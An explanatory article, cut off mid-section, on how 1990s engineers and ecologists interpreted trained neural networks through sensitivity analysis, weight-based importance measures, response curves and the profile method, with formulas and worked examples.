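# Sensitivity analysis and simulation for interpreting neural networks in the 1990s, and their limits on high-dimensional inputs

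## What did it mean to treat a neural network as a black box around 1990?

Sensitivity analysis of a neural network means changing one of its inputs and measuring how much the output changes. Simulation means running the trained network on made-up inputs. Both are usually forms of black-box probing, in which an investigator studies a network only by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Engineers were using these methods by about 1990, when people were already training networks to score loan applications and suggest diagnoses but had trouble saying why a network gave a particular answer.

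Many of those networks had a dozen or so named inputs, such as income or a medical symptom. An image has thousands of pixels, and a single pixel means little by itself. A method that suits a few named inputs may not work on images, depending on how the method works.

### The network as a function

A trained network is a function $f$ that turns $d$ input numbers, $x_1$ to $x_d$, into $K$ output numbers. A common design had one layer of "hidden" units between the inputs and the outputs. In the notation of Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, slightly adapted, hidden unit $j$ forms a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it:

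$$y_j=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ji}x_i+\theta_j,\qquad z_j=\sigma(y_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_j}}$$

Output $k$ then does the same with the hidden values:

$$u_k=\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_{jk}z_j+\phi_k,\qquad f_k(x)=\sigma(u_k)$$

The weight $w_{ji}$ connects input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_{jk}$ connects that hidden unit to output $k$. The constants $\theta_j$ and $\phi_k$ are biases. The sigmoid $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. For a yes-or-no decision, the user compares $f_k$ with a threshold.

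Training sets the weights automatically. Backpropagation, the training method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made famous in 1986, runs examples through the network, measures the error at the output, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to it. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Repeating this many times produces the final weights, which are a table of numbers.

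If the network has no hidden units, that table is readable. Levey (1992), in *A neural network with expert system functionality*, a patent application for the San Diego company HNC, explains that the weight between an input and an output then gives the direction and strength of the effect. But such a network cannot represent an effect that first rises and then falls, or an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A network with hidden units can represent both, because each input reaches each output by $J$ routes, and the slope of each route changes with the values of all the other inputs. This also makes the weights hard to read, which is what Levey meant when he complained that networks "function largely as black boxes".

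Around 1990, treating a neural network as a black box often meant choosing to set its weights aside because they explained so little. Investigators could often print out every weight, and Mak and Blanning describe the difficulty as "not a lack of information, but an abundance of information" that is hard to interpret. The term can mislead readers today because it now often suggests a system whose owner keeps its inner workings secret.

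### Why lenders and doctors wanted reasons

The obvious comparison for a neural network was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules written by people. Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991), notes that users can ask an expert system to list the rules that led to its conclusion. A neural network has no such list because it stores weights rather than rules.

The best-known example was MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antimicrobial drugs that had about 200 rules in 1975. Hansen and Rieger recount in *Interpretability in intelligent systems* that it could translate its rules into ordinary language and answer "why" and "how" questions. Its developers thought it self-evident that such programs would gain acceptance in medicine only with convincing explanations. Levey states that refusing a loan requires an explanation in terms of the applicant's data,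 though he names no law.

This comparison somewhat overstated the advantages of expert systems. A list of activated rules accurately records what the program did, but Hansen and Rieger point out that the user may not understand the rules, and a line of research on "explainable expert systems" developed to address that problem. Expert systems also could not learn from examples, so somebody had to find a human expert, translate that person's knowledge into rules and debug them.

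People therefore wanted a system that learned like a network but whose decisions could be explained like a rulebase's. One approach was to convert the trained network into rules. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this on problems from molecular biology and reported that the rules closely reproduced the network's accuracy. Levey's application also includes a rule generator. One of its rules for a loan network with thirteen inputs lists six input values that guarantee approval regardless of the other seven.

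### Probing, reading weights, analysing hidden units

Other methods kept the network as it was. The simplest was to probe it. Levey describes sensitivity analysis as something people already did: change an input, run the network again, and note whether the output changes in any meaningful way. In his medical example, the investigator changes one symptom and checks the diagnosis. To get a number out of this, one can move input $i$ up and down by a small amount $\delta$ and compute a finite difference:

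$$\frac{f_k(x+\delta e_i)-f_k(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The calculation takes two runs of the network per input and needs only the outputs. It would work equally well on any other program that takes numbers and returns a number.

As $\delta$ shrinks, the ratio approaches the derivative, and anyone who has the weights can calculate that exactly. Mak and Blanning derive it with the chain rule:

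$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}=f_k(1-f_k)\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_{jk}\,z_j(1-z_j)\,w_{ji}$$

Both expressions measure sensitivity, the change in an output per unit of change in one input at a given point. But calculating a derivative from the weights requires access to the inside of the network, so strictly speaking it is not black-box probing, even though both calculations are called sensitivity analysis.

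The formula also shows why raw weights are a poor guide to an input's influence. The factor $z_j(1-z_j)$ is the slope of hidden unit $j$. It peaks at 0.25 when $z_j$ is 0.5 and falls towards zero as $z_j$ nears 0 or 1. The unit is then saturated, and even a large weight leading into it has almost no effect on the output.

G. D. Garson's method, published in the magazine *AI Expert* in April 1991, reads the weights and leaves this slope out. In the form that Mak and Blanning give, rearranged here, the importance of input $i$ for output $k$ is

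$$G_{ik}=\frac{\sum_j |v_{jk}|\,r_{ji}}{\sum_j |v_{jk}|},\qquad r_{ji}=\frac{|w_{ji}|}{\sum_m |w_{jm}|}$$

Each hidden unit's importance is proportional to the size of its outgoing weight, and this importance is divided among the inputs according to the sizes of their weights into that unit. The inputs' scores add up to 100%. Because the formula uses absolute values, it cannot show whether an input pushes the output up or down.

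A tiny network shows what can go wrong. Give it two inputs, two hidden units and no biases. Input 1 feeds the hidden units with weights 2 and 2, input 2 feeds them with 1 and −1, and the hidden units feed the output with 1 and −1. Garson's formula assigns 67% of the importance to input 1. Yet the sum arriving at the output is

$$u=\sigma(2x_1+x_2)-\sigma(2x_1-x_2)$$

When $x_2=0$, the two terms cancel and input 1 has no effect. When $x_2=1$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2 cuts $u$ from 0.46 to 0.04. Input 1 matters a good deal, but only through its interaction with input 2, and a single percentage cannot express that. An alternative measure by Yoon and colleagues, which Mak and Blanning also describe, adds up the products $w_{ji}v_{jk}$ with their signs. It gives input 1 a score of zero, so the two formulas rank different inputs first even though they use the same weights.

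In practice the measures still disagreed, though less sharply. Mak and Blanning trained a network on the judgments of 36 business students about whether a firm should launch a new product, using seven yes-or-no variables. Garson's measure, Yoon's and their own all ranked the firm's market position as the most important input, but Garson's differed from the other two on the second. Three methods that used no neural network ranked expected growth in demand first, and Mak and Blanning could not explain why. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* later compared methods on simulated data and found that Garson's algorithm performed worst, although it was the one ecologists used most.

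The third approach was to work out what each hidden unit represented. It goes back at least to the 1986 backpropagation paper. According to *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024), that paper examined the weights of a network that told symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones, and concluded that the network had learned a correct and understandable algorithm. The approaches could overlap, as in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993).

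Mak and Blanning could interpret their product network only partly this way, even though it had just seven inputs and three hidden units. They labelled the first hidden unit "market attractiveness" because high expected demand and a long product life cycle contributed most to it. The second responded to firms that dominated their industry but were short of money, and the third to the reverse. These interpretations are sensible, but the effects of two inputs were spread over all three units, so the labels did not cover everything the network did.

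### One decision, a whole dataset, or a smaller network

People also probed networks for different purposes. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call a model globally interpretable if a person can follow its whole logic, and locally interpretable if they can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. A sensitivity is local in this sense because it is calculated at one point $x$.

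Levey explained a network's decision on a loan application by treating each known input in turn as unknown, typically by substituting the average, and recording how far the output moved. His example network had thirteen inputs, three hidden units and one output, and it approved the applicant. The number of new accounts was the largest factor in favour, and the time in the credit file was the only significant factor against. Levey warns that the same value can count for approval in one application and against it in another, depending on the other inputs. His procedure did not treat the network purely as a black box, because it used the weights to update the output. Each update used 6 weights, compared with 42 for a full run.

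Ranking inputs over a whole dataset is different from explaining a particular case, because an input can rank low overall and still settle that case. Garson's percentages rank inputs this way, as does Mak and Blanning's own measure, which averages the slope of each hidden unit over the training examples. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) also call such methods "global" in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, but they mean that the methods describe the model's average behaviour on a dataset. The rankings of the 1990s could show only this average behaviour, which is much less than following the model's whole logic.

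Much of the early work had the more practical aim of making networks smaller. Mozer and Smolensky published a technique in 1989 for trimming a network by assessing the relevance of its parts. In *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis* (1990), Takenaga, Abe and colleagues at Hitachi looked for inputs they could drop without lowering the recognition rate. If other inputs carry the same information, an engineer can delete an input that the network relied on heavily and train a new network that does just as well. But an explanation for a rejected loan applicant has to identify the inputs that the old network relied on.

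### Who used sensitivity analysis first?

Sensitivity analysis had been proposed for interpreting neural networks by 1991, although Guidotti and colleagues write that its use for "illuminating" the black box "was first proposed by Olden", meaning work from 2002. Levey described the technique by mid-1991 at the latest, and probably a year earlier. His European application was published on 29 January 1992, but HNC filed it on 1 July 1991, and it claims priority from a US application of 27 July 1990. Takenaga and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop in Tokyo in November 1990. Klimasauskas's article, which includes a C program that "explains" its own network, followed in 1991.

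None of them invented the technique. Levey calls it "conventional", and Klimasauskas says that he took it from nonparametric statistics. The survey's claim is true, at most, of the word "illuminating", which comes from the title of Olden and Jackson's 2002 article. The R documentation of *NeuralNetTools* gives the rest of the title as "a randomization approach for understanding variable contributions". Like Guidotti and colleagues, Molnar and colleagues overlook the earlier work. Their short history mentions neural networks of the 1960s and the importance measure built into random forests in 2001, but no sensitivity analysis of networks in between. Surveys probably miss the early accounts partly because they appeared in a patent application, a programmers' magazine and the proceedings of a workshop on machine vision.

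## How was the effect of a small change in one input measured?

Klimasauskas estimates sensitivities with the finite difference described earlier and calls the small change $\delta$ the "dither". His program runs the network once on an unaltered example, such as an applicant's data, and then twice for each input, once with the dither added and once with it subtracted. For a network with $d$ inputs and $K$ outputs, this takes $2d+1$ runs and gives a $K \times d$ matrix of sensitivities that applies only to that example.

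He illustrates the idea with an imaginary loan applicant. The network's output is 0.30, and it needs to reach 0.50 for approval.

| Change to the application | New output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Renting → owning | 0.31 | +0.01 |

Klimasauskas concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal and high expenses a secondary one. A 10% rise in income would be enough for approval, and he guesses that cutting expenses by 20 to 30% might also be enough. The table roughly supports his guess. Across the two expenses rows, the output changes by 0.0075 per percentage point, so raising it by the missing 0.20 would take a cut of about 27%. But this assumes that the slope stays the same well beyond the 10% change he tried.

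A single sensitivity would hide some of what is in this table. Raising income helps twice as much as lowering it hurts, but the program averages the two directions. Klimasauskas suggests reporting them separately. Switching from renting to owning isn't a small change, because the variable has only two values, with none in between over which to measure a slope.

His demonstration network had three inputs, five hidden units and two outputs, and he trained it on 36 examples. The first output was supposed to be 0 when input 2 was below 0.3 and 1 when input 2 was between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7, it was supposed to be 1 only if input 1 exceeded 0.5. Input 3 was noise. The program used a dither of 0.01 and tabulated the sensitivities over the range of inputs 1 and 2. The first output was most sensitive to input 1 when input 1 was between 0.45 and 0.55 and input 2 was above 0.7, the only region where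 input 1 was supposed to affect it. It was most sensitive to input 2 near 0.3 and 0.7. Away from these borders, small changes in the inputs had almost no effect.

Most of the noise input's weights were small compared with the others, but Klimasauskas noticed that the output was somewhat sensitive to all the inputs at the borders. At the point (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), which lies on a border where only input 2 should matter, the weights he printed give sensitivities of about −7.9, −18.5 and 3.0 for the first output to the three inputs. Klimasauskas attributes this to backpropagation, which builds a sharp border out of humps that don't fit together perfectly. The sensitivities correctly describe this network, whose output does depend on the noise there, but not the problem it was trained on.

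### The exact derivative

Anyone who has the weights can replace the dither with the exact derivative given earlier, which the chain rule builds up one step at a time. Moving $x_i$ by a tiny amount moves the sum arriving at hidden unit $j$ by $w_{ji}$ times that amount. The sigmoid then multiplies the movement by its own slope, which has a convenient form:

$$\sigma'(y)=\frac{e^{-y}}{(1+e^{-y})^2}=\sigma(y)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(y)\bigr)$$

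For each unit of a small change in input $i$, the hidden value $z_j$ changes by $z_j(1-z_j)w_{ji}$. Multiplying this by the weight $v_{jk}$ gives the hidden unit's contribution to output $k$, and the contributions from all $J$ hidden units add up. The output's sigmoid then multiplies the sum by $f_k(1-f_k)$, which gives the derivative of output $k$ with respect to input $i$.

Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, includes a conference paper with Malinowski and Cloete that writes all these derivatives as one matrix product. In the present notation it is

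$$S=F'\,V^{\top}Z'\,W$$

where $W$ and $V$ hold the two sets of weights, and $Z'$ and $F'$ are diagonal matrices of the slopes of the hidden and output units. Each extra hidden layer adds one more weight matrix and one more matrix of slopes. A single run of the network supplies all the slopes, however many inputs there are.

Paul Werbos, an early developer of backpropagation, recommended exact derivatives over perturbing the inputs because they were more accurate and easier to compute. Hashem tested them by training a network to approximate $\sin(4x)$, whose derivative is known, for $x$ between −1 and 1. The network's derivative closely followed the true one, though a smooth curve with one input is a very easy test.

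The formula for the derivative also explains why methods that only read the weights often give similar rankings. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so

$$\left|\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right|\le\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{J}|v_{jk}|\,|w_{ji}|$$

An input with small weights therefore can't have a large sensitivity unless the weights from the hidden units to the output are huge, though an input with large weights can still have a small sensitivity. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey of ways to rank a network's inputs, treats the two approaches as separate philosophies, one based on the weights and the other on changes in the network's output or its probability of error.

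### When the output has stopped moving

A sensitivity can be exactly right and still be a poor explanation. Take the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sigma(10x_1+2x_2-5)$$

with both inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. At (0.5, 0) the output is 0.5 and the sigmoid's slope is 0.25, so the sensitivities are 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. At (1, 0) the output is 0.993 and the slope has dropped to 0.0066. The sensitivities are now about 0.066 and 0.013.

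Both sensitivities are close to zero when the output is 0.993, even though $x_1$ produced nearly all of that output. Setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower it to 0.007. The output is saturated, so a small change in $x_1$ hardly affects it. Sensitivities tend to be smallest in the clearest cases, which makes it awkward to explain decisions with them.

Klimasauskas warns that an input can matter even if a small change in it has no effect, since the same change might have a very large effect when the other inputs have different values. His example is the price of software. At $500, the sensitivity is −0.5 for someone who only wants to learn about neural networks, because a higher price puts them off. It is +1.0 for a buyer with a particular application in mind, who takes a higher price as a sign of a better tool.

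When small changes in all the inputs have little or no effect, his remedy is to enlarge the dither until the output changes noticeably. At (1, 0) in the example above, a dither of 0.5 gives sensitivities of 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0.016 for $x_2$. The influence of $x_1$ is now visible, but the result depends on the size of the dither. The ratio of the two sensitivities has risen from 5 to 32 although the function is the same. One of the probes also sets $x_1$ to 1.5, which is outside its range. Nearly all of the change comes from the other probe, since lowering $x_1$ to 0.5 reduces the output by 0.493, while raising it to 1.5 increases the output by less than 0.007.

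Klimasauskas also proposes using the size of the dither as a rough guide to confidence. If a tiny dither changes the output a lot, the example is near a decision boundary, and a user should trust the decision less.

### Averaging over many examples

To rank the inputs of a whole network, one has to combine the sensitivities from many examples into one number per input, and there are several ways to do it. A function that Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, use to demonstrate their software shows how much the choice matters:

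$$Y=X_1^2-0.5\,X_2+0.1\,\varepsilon$$

The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A third input, $X_3$, has no effect on $Y$. The slope with respect to $X_1$ is $2X_1$, and the slope with respect to $X_2$ is always −0.5. If $s_n$ is the sensitivity at example $n$, the usual summaries give approximately these values for the function itself:

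| Summary | Formula | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n$ | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean absolute | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lvert s_n\rvert$ | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Root mean square | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n^2}$ | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | $\max_n \lvert s_n\rvert$ | around 7, rising with more data | 0.5 |

$X_1$ ranks level with the useless $X_3$ by the plain mean, because the positive and negative slopes for $X_1$ cancel. It ranks first by the other three summaries. Cancellation happens with real data too. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. Warmer weather lowered demand in winter, when people were heating their homes, and raised it in summer, when they were cooling them. A signed average over the year would mix these two effects and could make temperature look unimportant.

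Zurada and his co-authors use the three summaries that ignore signs. The root mean square matches how the network was trained, because training minimises a squared error. The mean absolute value may be better when the sensitivities differ greatly in size. The maximum avoids overlooking an input that matters in only a few examples, but a few outliers can also make a useless input look important.

They tested these measures by using them to decide which inputs to delete. In the first experiment, a network had four inputs and two outputs. The first output depended on inputs 1 and 2, and the second on inputs 2 and 3. The root mean square correctly identified input 4 as the only one neither output needed, and a new network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When they deleted a needed input instead, the new network couldn't learn the task.

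Their second experiment was harder, with 20 inputs, four outputs and noisy data. Seven inputs affected the outputs, two of them very weakly. All three measures ranked the inputs in the same order, with the two weak inputs below some that had no effect. The maximum also left no clear gap between the inputs worth keeping and the rest. So the measures could find the strong inputs, but a low score didn't prove that an input was irrelevant.

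Ranking inputs by score does not show which ones score too low to keep. To provide a baseline, Belue and Bauer proposed adding an input of pure noise to the data and training the network many times from different starting weights. An input is worth keeping if its average score is clearly above the noise input's range of scores.

Besides ranking inputs, sensitivities could be used to choose between trained networks before anyone tried to explain them. *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability* (Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, 1995) connects a network's sensitivity to small input changes with its ability to handle new examples.

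### Units and scaling

All of these numbers depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose that $x_1$ in the sigmoid example represents an income of up to $100,000. If the network receives it in dollars instead, with the weight adjusted to match, the predictions stay the same, but the sensitivity to income at the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 0.000025. The other input, whose sensitivity is still 0.5, now appears 20,000 times as important as income.

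Zurada deals with this by multiplying each sensitivity by the range of the input and dividing it by the range of the output:

$$\tilde s_{ki}=s_{ki}\,\frac{\max x_i-\min x_i}{\max f_k-\min f_k}$$

Scaling by the range is unnecessary if all the data were already scaled to a common range before training. Pizarroso and colleagues likewise tell users to normalise the inputs. A weakness of scaling by the range is that one extreme value stretches the range and raises the input's score.

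Percentage changes, as in the loan example, are easier for an applicant to understand. Klimasauskas points out that a 10% change in the raw data may be a large or a small step for the network, depending on how the data were transformed. He advises changing the raw data and measuring the change in the output. This is sensible for advising an applicant, but a 10% change leaves a value of zero unchanged, and it may be routine in one input and rare in another. Any choice of scale affects how the inputs rank, so a ranking is only as meaningful as the comparison between their units.

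### Which points should count?

One could average the sensitivities over every possible combination of input values. If $\Omega$ is the region that the inputs can cover and $|\Omega|$ is its volume, the average is

$$\bar s_i=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\int_{\Omega}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|dx$$

In practice this means using a grid, and grids grow very quickly: ten values for each of ten inputs already make ten billion points.

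Ruck (1990), in *Characterization of Multilayer Perceptrons and Their Application to Multisensor Automatic Target Detection*, proposed a measure that required less computation. The method moves one input of a training example through evenly spaced values across its range, holding the other inputs fixed. It repeats this for each input and each example, then adds up the absolute derivatives at all the resulting points. With 100 examples, ten inputs and ten values per input, this gives 10,000 points.

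One can also draw points at random from the whole region, or use only the real examples. Guo and Uhrig used real examples to study a nuclear power plant. They averaged the absolute derivatives of a network that modelled the plant's heat rate, and used the averages to rank the variables that most affected the heat rate. They then trained a second network to predict the most influential variable from the others, to find out what the plant's staff might adjust.

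The average sensitivity depends on which inputs it is taken over. In the sigmoid example, the averages over the whole square from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are about 0.98 for $x_1$ and 0.20 for $x_2$. If the real examples all lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0), two well-separated classes, the averages over those examples are 0.066 and 0.013, about fifteen times smaller, because no example lies near the border between the classes. Real data can miss the region where the output changes most. A grid or random points will cover that region, but they also include combinations of inputs that never occur, where training has not constrained the network's output.

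The inputs may still rank in the same order whichever points are averaged. In the sigmoid example, $x_1$ is five times as important as $x_2$ at every point, so every average gives the same ratio. The choice of points also made little difference in tests on three artificial problems, each with one useful input and one input of pure noise. In networks with a single hidden unit, the useful input scored about nine times as high as the noise on the first problem, whichever points were averaged, and 14 to 18 times as high on the other two. A single hidden unit guarantees this agreement because it fixes the ratio at every point. But averages over real data and over the whole region were also close to each other in networks with more hidden units.

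This is a good reason to use the real examples, which take little work to obtain and are at least realistic. But it only weakly supports the claim that the choice of points never matters, because these problems had no interaction between useful inputs. In Klimasauskas's network, input 1 matters only when input 2 is above 0.7, so input 1's score depends directly on how many of the chosen points have input 2 above that value.

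### Keeping the whole distribution

Another response to the averaging problem is to look at how the sensitivities are spread out. NeuralSens is a package for the statistical language R that calculates exact derivatives for networks built with several common R packages. Besides the root mean square, it gives the mean and the standard deviation for each input. The three are related:

$$\text{RMS}^2=\text{mean}^2+\text{SD}^2$$

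If the mean and standard deviation are both near zero, the input has no visible effect in the data. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is close to a straight line. A large standard deviation means the effect varies. In the demonstration, the network's sensitivity to $X_1$ had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2, so the standard deviation showed an effect that a signed average misses. The software can also plot the sensitivities over time or against the value of the input, and such plots showed the winter and summer effects in the Madrid data.

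Pizarroso and colleagues call a large standard deviation a sign of a non-linear effect, but it can also come from an interaction. If $f=x_1x_2$, the output is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, but the slope is $x_2$, which varies between examples. They also claim that a network which predicts accurately enough will have the same derivatives regardless of its structure and training. In the tests with a noise input, however, networks that had more hidden units than they needed and trained for longer became more sensitive to the noise, with no change in their error rate. Sensitivity analysis can therefore give different estimates of which inputs matter for two networks that predict equally well.

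Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, go further and replace the single average with a whole family of them:

$$M_\alpha=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|s_n|^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$, $M_\alpha$ is the mean absolute sensitivity, at $\alpha=2$ it is the root mean square, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the maximum. Plotting $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ gives an "α-curve" for each input. A flat curve means that the slope has the same size at every example. A curve that starts low and climbs steeply means that a small change in the input has little effect on the output at most examples but a large effect at a few.

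Their main demonstration uses 50,000 random examples of

$$Y=X_1^2+2X_2+\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$$

The usual averages rank $X_3$ far below the other two inputs, but its α-curve rises above that of $X_2$ at high values of $\alpha$ because the cube root is extremely steep near zero. Pizarroso and colleagues treat this as local importance that the other methods miss.

Whether this counts as importance is debatable. The slope for $X_3$ exceeds the constant slope of 2 for $X_2$ only when $X_3$ is within about 0.002 of zero, which is true of fewer than one example in 500. Moving $X_3$ across that interval changes $Y$ by less than 0.03, so the step that the α-curve detects is very steep but tiny. The curve would be more useful for a variable that acts like a switch, where a steep slope comes with a large change in the output. The example also takes its derivatives from the formula, so it tests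 how the derivatives are summarized but doesn't show that a trained network would learn the step.

On a real dataset, the methods disagreed much more. A network trained to predict California house prices was most sensitive to latitude and longitude. SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs, gave location little importance. When Pizarroso and colleagues shuffled the latitudes and longitudes, the network's predictions apparently became more accurate. They trust the sensitivities because a map shows that location strongly affects prices. But the map doesn't show how much the network relied on location, which is what the methods were supposed to measure. If shuffling the locations did improve the predictions, the network may have been sensitive to location but used it badly.

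They acknowledge that a rising α-curve can come from either an interaction or a non-linear effect of one input, and leave telling them apart for future work. One way to do this is to use second derivatives. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_m$ measures how the slope for one input changes as another input moves, so it is zero everywhere if the two don't interact. In the early 1980s, Werbos already recommended calculating second derivatives at each data point.

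## How were networks run on made-up inputs to trace their behaviour?

A sensitivity describes what a network does close to one point. To see what happens over an input's whole range, an investigator can hold the other inputs at typical values, move the one input from its lowest value to its highest in steps, and run the network at each step. Plotting the output against that input gives a response curve. If $c_1$ to $c_d$ are the typical values, the response curve for input $i$ is

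$$r_i(t)=f(c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},\,t,\,c_{i+1},\dots,c_d)$$

For the earlier function $\sigma(10x_1+2x_2-5)$, with $x_2$ held at 0.5, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 gives outputs of 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00. Most of the change happens in the middle of the range, and a decision with a threshold of 0.5 flips at $x_1=0.4$. Saturation is much less of a problem for this sweep than for a single sensitivity, because the sweep covers the steep part of the curve as well as the flat part.

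The curve still depends on where the other inputs are held. If $x_1$ is 0.5, sweeping $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88. If $x_1$ is 1, the same sweep raises it only from 0.993 to 0.999. The other inputs are usually held at their averages, but the average of a yes-or-no input is a fraction, so the "average" loan applicant might have a home-ownership value of 0.6 when every real applicant has either 0 or 1.

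### Sweeping to find useless inputs

Takenaga and colleagues used sweeps to decide which inputs a network for recognising digits did not need. The network had 12 inputs, each a feature extracted from the image of a digit, and 10 outputs, one per digit. They trained it on 200 examples, 20 of each digit, and measured its error rate on about 7,500 others.

They began with the possible shapes of a response curve. In the formula for the derivative, the sigmoid slopes are always positive, so only the products $w_{ji}v_{jk}$ can make the sensitivity negative. If none of an input's products for a given output is negative, the response curve never falls, whatever the values of the other inputs. If none is positive, it never rises. If the signs are mixed, the curve combines rising and falling effects, and the other inputs can affect which is stronger. So for some inputs the weights alone determine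 the direction of the effect, and a sweep is needed only to find its size.

The selection procedure worked on one digit at a time. For the digit 3, for example, it set all 12 inputs to their averages over the training examples of 3, then swept one input through its range. It compared the response curve of the output for 3 with that of the strongest of the other nine outputs. If the curves crossed, changing that input alone could change the network's answer from 3 to another digit, so the input was marked as useful for that digit. It was marked as redundant if the output for 3 stayed higher throughout.

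Doing this for every input and every digit produced a table of 120 marks. They deleted the inputs that were redundant for almost all digits, trained a new network on the remaining inputs and repeated the procedure. When a deletion worsened the recognition rate, they went back to the previous network.

This rule is stricter than a test for low sensitivity, since an input can change an output substantially without changing which output is highest. The rule can also mark an input as redundant when the network relies on it. Suppose two inputs feed an output $\sigma(10x_1+10x_2-5)$ and the average example has both at 1. Lowering either one to 0 leaves the output at 0.993, so neither seems necessary, but lowering both drops it to 0.007. Sweeping one input at a time can't reveal that the network needs at least one of them. Retraining the network and checking its recognition rate guarded against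 such mistakes, so the sweeps were needed only to suggest candidates for deletion.

Takenaga and colleagues applied the procedure to two networks with six hidden units each. They drew the starting weights of network A at random between 0 and 0.5, and those of network B between −0.5 and 0.5. The procedure cut both networks from 12 inputs to 8, and their error rates fell. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer weights to set with only 200 training examples.

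Both networks lost features 4, 10 and 12, but A also lost feature 7, while B lost feature 2. The most likely reason for the difference is that features 2 and 7 carry overlapping information, so a network needs only one of them. Takenaga and colleagues call the eight remaining inputs "optimal", but they found two different sets. Either set is enough for a smaller network, but the features that seemed to distinguish the digits depended partly on the random numbers that training started from.

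### Sweeping at several levels

Ecologists plotted response curves for a different reason, to learn about the animals. Networks fitted their data much better than ordinary regression. Lek (1996), in *Application of Neural Networks to Modeling Nonlinear Relationships in Ecology*, reports that a network accounted for 96% of the variation in the density of trout spawning sites ($R^2 = 0.96$). Multiple regression accounted for 47%, or 72% with transformed variables. But a network doesn't provide a coefficient for each variable, as a regression does.

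Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996), in *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, used a method that became known as the profile method. Their data came from 232 stretches of 13 streams in the French Pyrenees, where they had sampled about 12,000 trout. The network predicted trout density from eight inputs, including elevation, depth, water velocity and the area of shelter. It had eight hidden units and an $R^2$ of 0.879.

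A response curve depends on the values at which the other inputs are held, so they used five settings of those inputs instead of one. For each input, they chose 12 evenly spaced values between its minimum and maximum in the data. At each value they ran the network five times, with the other seven inputs all at their minimum, then all at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum. They plotted the median of the five outputs at each value, which gave a profile of 12 points. The eight profiles required 480 runs.

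Some of the profiles matched what biologists had already found. Predicted density rose with the area of shelter up to about 2% and then levelled off, the same limit that an earlier statistical analysis of Pyrenean trout had found. Elevation had one of the two strongest effects, with the highest densities between 600 and 1,000 metres, about where summer water temperatures suit brown trout best.

The profile for elevation was also unexpected. The predicted density fell steeply between 1,000 and 1,300 metres and then stayed level up to 1,900 metres, although the climate keeps getting harsher. Lek and colleagues suggest that gorges at 900 to 1,300 metres may block the fish, which would explain the steep fall. Alternatively, the network may have used elevation partly to tell the streams apart. The 232 stretches came from only 51 sites, and stretches at the same site must have had similar elevations.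 The profile can't distinguish these explanations because it only shows how the network's prediction changes with elevation.

Lek and colleagues call the approach preliminary and say they could judge it only by comparing the curves with what was known from the field. This is a reasonable check on the model as a whole, but it helps least where a curve shows something new. They also doubted whether all the made-up combinations were valid, since some of them were not in the training data. One of the inputs was the Froude number, which is calculated from velocity and depth, so a profile that changes the depth while holding velocity and the Froude number fixed describes conditions that could hardly occur.

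The other seven inputs all increase together across the five settings, so if the five curves differ, they don't show which of the seven is responsible. Taking the median also discards the differences between the curves, which were the reason for using several settings.

### Averaging the curve over the data

Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, replaced the artificial settings with real ones. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, was mainly concerned with models built from many small decision trees, but he notes that his method works for any "black box", including neural networks. Let $x_S$ be the input or inputs of interest and $x_C$ all the others. The partial dependence of $f$ on $x_S$ is

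$$\bar f_S(x_S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f\bigl(x_S,\;x_C^{(n)}\bigr)$$

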